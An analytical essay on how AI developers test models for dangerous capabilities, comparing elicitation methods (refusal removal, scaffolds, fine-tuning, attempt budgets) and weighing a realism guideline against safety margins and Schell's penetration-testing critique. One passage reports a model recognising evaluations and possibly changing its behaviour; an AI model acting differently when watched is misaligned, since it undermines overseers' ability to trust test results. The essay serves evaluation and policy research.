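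Realism now appears in the definition of CB-2, the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic describes the assumed user as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, and says it is interested in teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". This specifies the attacker more clearly than version 2.2 did, but Anthropic could adopt it and still test the model with a poor scaffold.

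Anthropic may still be eliciting its models' abilities despite the change. It now handles its obligations under California's law and the EU Code in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic relies on the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, Appendix 3.2 applies to its tests regardless of what the Responsible Scaling Policy omits.

### Other developers' policies

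OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar aim to Anthropic's version 2.2. OpenAI's tests were supposed to approximate the most that the attacker in a given threat model could get from an AI model, with the model at its strongest settings, almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI would adjust the tests to the access it expected the attacker to have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it planned to release, as it did with gpt-oss four months later.

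Microsoft's framework of February 2025 included fine-tuning as a normal part of elicitation, alongside prompting, scaffolding and tools. Testers were also expected to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers in the framework's threat models. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a less demanding aim, which was to give models suitable scaffolding so that the tests would cover the systems people were likely to build with them. That is closer to the Code's second condition, on expected use, than to its first.

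In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. The low scores are a reason not to treat the existence of a policy as evidence of a good test, but they don't show that a company elicits its models' capabilities poorly, because the criteria range from setting limits on risk to company governance.

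### What eight developers reported

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported for one model each, using the Code's Appendix 3.2 as its standard.

| Model | Refusals removed | Tools and scaffold | Attempts and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, for chemical, biological and nuclear tests | Tools for hacking and weapons tests, and a scaffold for hacking | Five attempts on long virology tasks, flexible token limits in hacking |
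| GPT-5 | Yes, "where relevant" | Tools for hacking, and scaffolds where relevant | Twelve attempts in hacking |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not listed | Tools and scaffolds for hacking | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking |
| Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all reported using tools, a scaffold and repeated attempts in at least some of their dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI did not specify in its system card which tests used which techniques, so readers could not tell whether a particular low score came from a test that tried hard to draw out the model's abilities.

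The number of attempts also varied a good deal. If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once is about 23% in five independent attempts, 46% in twelve and 92% in fifty. Five attempts may be reasonable for a long virology task when people have to grade the answers. In hacking, a computer can check the result, so an attacker could easily make more than twelve attempts.

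In tests of whether Gemini could do machine-learning research, Google reported using 43 runs of 45 minutes in one arrangement and 16 runs of two hours in another. Both total about 32 hours, so a reader can see whether the model benefited more from extra attempts or longer ones. This detail is more useful than saying only that the developer used "scaffolding".

The comparison lists no fine-tuning to improve a harmful skill in any of the eight models. OpenAI mentioned custom training, but its only example was the helpful-only version. Removing refusals exposes a model's existing capabilities, but an attacker with the weights could also add to them through further training.

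"Not mentioned" describes only what the developers reported, and some of these five companies may have done careful work without publishing it. But three of the five models in that row (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6) could be downloaded, and fine-tuning is most necessary in realistic tests of such models.

 

Gringras and Salahshoor found in their May 2026 audit that academic papers often leave out even basic settings. Their finding is a warning about academic studies in general and should not be read as an estimate for dangerous-capability tests.

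### What the 2026 reports add

The next table covers newer models and gpt-oss, the open-weight model whose developer described its elicitation most fully. "Fine-tuning" here means training to improve the dangerous skill, not just to remove refusals. A dash means the point remains open, not that the developer refused to disclose it.

| Model | Refusals removed | Tools | Fine-tuning | Budget stated | Human trial |
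|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Partly, through looser safeguards | Yes, with some problems | – | 16 hours per biology task | 32 participants, no control group |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Yes, for influence campaigns | Yes, for coding and computer use | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Yes, for influence campaigns and some outside tests | Yes, for coding and computer use | – | – | Expert and non-expert teams |
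| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | Yes, for hacking | – | – | Expert-led hacking tests |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Yes | Yes, a browser and hacking tools | Yes | Millions of dollars for the assumed attacker | None, only expert scores for comparison |

Even the column on refusals is hard to fill in with a yes or no. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. The first description is more accurate, since the model still refused many malicious coding requests. A result for "Mythos 5.1" therefore falls between what the public could get from the model and what a thief could get after training it not to refuse. Outside evaluators tested versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

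Removing refusals doesn't make the rest of a test realistic. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

In biology evaluations, the result depends heavily on who is using the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic based most of its case for placing the model below the higher threshold on the model's failures in tests with expert and non-expert teams. The model had not shown good enough strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or a sound sense of its own limits. The case would be weaker if those teams worked under a handicap that a real group could remove.

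Something similar may have happened with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Teams in that exercise reported "significant operational issues" with the products and tools they were using, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic did not necessarily attribute these issues to the model. The participants had only 16 hours, whereas a real group with several months could fix such problems or switch to other software. So although the test included tools, as the Code requires, it probably underestimated what a patient team could do.

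### Where the criticism still applies

The criticism that developers test without tools or scaffolds no longer applies to the leading closed models, though it may still apply to many academic studies. Outsiders can't tell whether it applies to developers that publish nothing about their methods.

Based on public evidence, the criticism about fine-tuning is still largely fair, with the gpt-oss study as the main exception. For a closed model, leaving out fine-tuning matters most if a state might steal the weights.

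Budgets are the hardest part to check. A developer may report how many attempts it allowed but not what they cost, how long its staff spent on the scaffold, or whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the test's budget is closer to that of an attacker with $1,000 or one with $1 million.

Outsiders also can't easily judge whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs that such recognition had influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit measured conduct, not dangerous skills, so the figure is not evidence of sandbagging. But Cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour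 changed. The Code asks developers to minimise deception during evaluations, and readers would need those details to judge whether they had.

Under the Code, developers send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish a summary only in limited circumstances. CSET criticises the chapter for this lack of transparency. The AI Office could compare a developer's scenarios with the tools, training and computing its testers had. Unless it publishes what it finds, outsiders will still rely on what each developer chooses to put in its system card.

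## Arguments for and against adopting the realism guideline

The Air Force team considered one kind of attacker, a foreign agent, but AI models face many kinds. Anyone who adopts the guideline for AI must first decide which of them testers should imitate, and that choice alone can determine whether a model falls above or below a danger threshold.

### Three readings of the guideline

Testers could match today's typical attacker, the most capable plausible attacker, or whoever may use the model over its lifetime. Suppose a developer has promised to restrict any model that completes at least 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. A new model scores 20% with a simple scaffold and one attempt per network. It scores 55% with fine-tuning, a custom scaffold and many attempts, and 35% with the same setup against networks that have active defenders.

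| Reading | Relevant score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attacker today, with an ordinary account and simple tools | 20% | Release without restrictions |
| Most capable plausible attacker | 35% against guarded targets, 55% against unguarded ones | Depends on the target |
| Anyone who may use the model over its lifetime | At least 55% | Restrict |

Under the second reading, the better estimate depends on the target. A state that wants files from one well-guarded ministry faces defenders, so 35% is the better estimate, unless the ministry's suppliers hold the same files on unguarded networks, in which case 55% is better. Under the lifetime reading, 55% is only a starting point because attackers' tools will improve, and even the 35% result is 15 points below the threshold.

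The developer also has to set the threshold for the same conditions as the test. If the developer chose 50% with undefended networks in mind, a score of 35% against defenders does not show that the model is safe. Defended networks would need a separate, probably lower, threshold.

### What a stated attacker adds

The main argument for the guideline is that a weak test can give a reassuring result that is badly wrong. In the example, a developer that tested only the bare model would see a score 30 points below the threshold and might not investigate further. It could correct the mistake later if it hosted the model, but not if it had released the weights.

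Stating the assumed attacker also makes results comparable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the hacking thresholds of three leading developers. Google DeepMind's depended on how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" threshold depended on what the model could do, so a model could cross it without crossing Google's. Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold.

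Anterola and colleagues propose converting such thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

One way to estimate the harm AI adds is to subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it for each kind of attack, then add up the differences. The total is then adjusted by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

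This calculation can include both typical and exceptional attackers. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, AI raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, and each success costs $100,000. The extra harm is $10 million a year. If a state makes five attempts a year, AI raises its success rate from 20% to 40%, and each success costs $200 million, the extra harm is $200 million a year. A test that matched only the typical attacker would miss most of the extra harm. If criminals made 500,000 attempts instead, they would cause $500 million of extra harm, which would be most of the total.

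Realistic tests could supply the success rates, but the other numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set any figure for biology.

### How much a finished model can improve

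The lifetime reading requires evaluators to allow for tools that nobody has built yet. The best-known evidence on how far such tools might go comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques for improving a trained model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They put these on a common scale:

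compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the technique ÷ training compute actually used

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5.

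Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. At those rates, improving GPT-4 would have cost between $5,000 and $500,000. The professional criminals and crime syndicates on RAND's scale of attackers could afford that. These figures leave out labour, and some techniques also made the model far more expensive to run.

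The survey is now mainly useful as history. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and warned that inventors of a technique may test it on tasks that favor it. A technique that greatly improves arithmetic may not help at all in biology. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques. Developers have since built some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their models before release, which leaves less for an attacker to add.

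Newer results show that a better scaffold can raise a model's score without any change to the model. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a scaffold that its developers refined on their own model-training work and then ran on a separate test, PostTrainBench. Compared with the default scaffold, it raised GLM-5.2's average score from 30.3 to 37.2 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 35.7 to 42.3.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that AI models built for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. On one platform, scaffolds built by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by up to 0.31, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds it built for itself. A better model released later can therefore design tools for an older one, as well as supply it with training data.

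METR's study of GPT-4 is evidence on the other side, since the best scaffold brought no statistically significant improvement over the simplest. The size of the gain evidently depends on the task and on how much the developer has already done. The lifetime reading is sound in principle, but these studies do not give evaluators a single number to add to every score.

### Cost, delay and false alarms

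Full elicitation takes time that a developer may not have before a release. It also delays access for honest users, including people who would use the model to repair software. The models tested in the laboratory trial with novices were outdated by the time its results appeared.

Evaluators can limit the cost by starting with a cheap test. If the bare model already scores above 50%, they can stop, because better equipment would only strengthen the case for restrictions. If it scores far below, they can give it a few days with a good public scaffold and repeated attempts, which may cost very little in hacking. They need the most expensive configurations only for models that come near the threshold. This answers the objection about cost fairly well for hacking but less well for biology, where laboratory work has no cheap substitute.

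Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may also need less exhaustive tests if it monitors how customers use a hosted model and cuts off dangerous uses. However, such monitoring fails if someone steals the weights, and it cannot work for an open-weight model.

Another objection is that determined testers can give a model a dangerous ability it didn't have. If they train it on hundreds of worked attacks, its higher score may reflect what they taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviors a model can already reach more reliable, and creation as extending the range of behaviors it can reach. A higher score after fine-tuning does not by itself show which has happened.

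For a misuse test, whether training revealed a skill or created it matters less than whether the attacker could do the same training. If a crime syndicate could collect the worked attacks and pay for the computing, the danger is real even if the training created the skill. But if the examples came from a laboratory's confidential models, the result is a false alarm about that syndicate. The realism guideline would catch this error because it rules out unrealistic advantages as well as handicaps, while a policy of eliciting as much as possible would not.

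### Attackers that nobody specified

One argument against the guideline is that specifying an attacker for a general-purpose model gives a false sense of precision. The Air Force could state what an attacker would want from Multics because the system had a specific use in the Pentagon, but a general-purpose model can help with many kinds of harm, including some its developer has never considered.

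The objection is correct that no list of attackers will be complete. But evaluators who don't write one still make assumptions about attackers when they choose tools, testers and a budget. If they state those assumptions, a critic can point out a missing attacker and the developer can add a test. Anterola and colleagues found this useful even in biology, where they could not calculate a threshold but could identify which evidence was missing. The harder problem is that people may not notice a missing attacker until someone has caused harm.

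Even when the attacker is well specified, a small test team may be less likely to find a successful technique than all outside groups combined. Suppose an in-house team has a 30% chance of finding a technique that would take a model over the threshold, and each of a hundred outside groups has only a 2% chance. If the outside groups search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real groups often try the same ideas, which lowers the figure, but once one group publishes a successful technique, everyone can use it.

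Realistic testing cannot remove this disadvantage, but developers can reduce it by inviting several outside teams with different backgrounds and by repeating tests when better tools appear. If a single team fails to reach the threshold, that is still weak evidence about what all outsiders could do over several years.

### Whether to publish the methods

A team that finds the best scaffold and training data for a harmful task has done some of an attacker's preparation. If the team publishes them so that others can check the result, attackers can copy them.

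Karger and Schell argued that secrecy would not stop a capable attacker and might delay a proper repair. But the Air Force released their report only after repairing the flaws, and the compiler trap door that Thompson borrowed from the report had no simple repair.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why openness often works for ordinary software flaws. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet, and the patch removes the flaw completely. They argue that AI researchers should not assume the same conditions hold for their own work.

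The comparison between Multics and AI models is weakest when a model's weights are open. If someone publishes a method for retraining a downloaded model to do harm, the developer cannot patch the copies that attackers already have. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Developers lack even that remedy, because they cannot replace an attacker's copy of a model.

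The comparison is stronger for scaffolds that find software flaws, because the software's maker can run the same scaffold and fix them. It is weaker in biology, where a published method could help someone make a virus that has no vaccine.

Who benefits also depends on what the testers publish. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help attackers most when they can use a method but could not have discovered it, which they call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A state may gain little because it can find the method itself. A general description may be useless to a novice, but finished code could let that novice use the method. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could make the same excuse.

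Evaluators can therefore publish the attacker specification, the budget, the score and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. They can withhold dangerous training data, prompts and code from the public and show them only to a regulator or a trusted outside team. Other researchers could then compare results and question the assumptions, though they could not repeat the test exactly.

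### Schell's objection

Schell thought that a failed break-in proved almost nothing, because testers search where their experience leads them and an enemy needs only one flaw that the testers overlooked. In *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, Schell, Downey and Popek (1973) warned against accepting the "illusory results of penetration teams" as a demonstration of security. They wrote these notes in the second half of 1972, while the Multics test was still under way.

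In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) gave practical reasons for the same view. New teams tended to find new holes, even after earlier teams had found all they could. Repairs could also add flaws, and Schell reports that his team used one such flaw to break into Honeywell's newer Multics machine. He thought the Air Force was fortunate that its computers were so easy to penetrate, because the greater danger would come when a team failed and people believed the system was secure.

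Schell's alternative was the security kernel. He and his colleagues had required that it check every attempt to reach protected data, be safe from tampering by anything else, and be simple enough for experts to verify. By 1974 a laboratory had built one with about 1,000 instructions. Schell mentions in passing that a team of testers tried and failed to penetrate it. By his argument, their failure was much weaker evidence than the mathematical proof that the kernel's design was secure.

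Hebbard and colleagues took a more practical position in their study of the Michigan system, treating penetration testing as a cost-effective way to improve security until designs such as the kernel became available. AI developers are in a similar position today, but it is less clear what better design they are waiting for.

A proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen. For the kernel's designers, it was that a user without the right clearance must not read a secret file. "Meaningfully help a novice to make a weapon" has no comparable definition, because it depends on the novice, the advice and what the novice does next. A model's abilities are also spread across its weights, not held in a small component that experts could isolate and check.

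A design like the kernel could still protect the systems around a model. A small, verified program could control every connection that a hosted model makes, or every request to copy its weights. It might have prevented the intrusions during the 2026 hacking tests if it had covered every route to the internet. But it would not make the model's written advice harmless or stop an attacker from using weights they had already obtained.

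Schell's objection is therefore strongest against treating a low score as proof of safety. A failed attempt under realistic conditions can still inform a decision about the next few months, because it shows what a particular team could not do with the resources it had.

### A better test or a safety margin

Developers could instead keep a weaker test and act well before a model reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available techniques and then adding a margin for future ones. They suggest adding it by lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass. By their account, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated passing half the tasks as enough to meet the threshold.

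A margin takes almost no effort to apply. In the worked example, a 30-point margin would lower the trigger from 50% to 20%, which the bare model would just reach. But the same rule would also restrict a model that scored 20% bare and only 25% with full equipment. The more realistic test would distinguish the two models by measuring what each can do when fully equipped.

The weaker test is adequate when a model is very far from the threshold. For example, a bare score of 2% would still be 18 points below the lowered trigger. Near the threshold, the better test is usually worth the extra effort, because the wide margin restricts harmless models and the narrow one misses dangerous ones. Evaluators also need to test at least some models realistically to know whether 30 points is the right margin.

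A realistic test does not remove the need for a safety margin, because it covers only the tools that exist when it is run. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a margin especially before the release of open weights. An open-weight model's margin has to last for as long as people use the model, whereas a hosted model's has to last only until the next test, if the developer is willing to act on the result.

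### What evidence would set the margin

Developers have sometimes promised a margin without giving its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for acknowledging that later improvements were uncertain without stating how much it allowed for them. It adds that reasoning models need particular attention because an attacker can often get better results from them by paying for more computing. Developers should therefore state both the attacker's budget and the length of time that a margin covers.

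Forecasts have been of little help so far. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict these gains for use in risk assessments, but they describe their work as incomplete and partly guesswork. Davidson and colleagues say researchers would need to find out how gains combine, whether they reach a ceiling, how quickly they grow, and who has discovered them and with what resources.

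Evaluators could collect much of this by keeping old models and retesting them. Suppose they retest ten models a year after release, using the best tools then available to a crime syndicate, and the scores rise by 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14 and 25 points. A margin of 14 points would have covered nine of the ten. That margin might not be enough after two years, for an attacker with a state's budget, or in a different subject, so evaluators would need separate records for each case.

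They would also need to measure complete attacks. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages have worked. A model with an 80% chance at each of five stages completes about 33% of attacks. If better tools raise each chance to 87%, it completes about 50%. A margin of seven points might look ample in tests of single stages, but the same gain at every stage would make the whole attack 17 points more likely to succeed.
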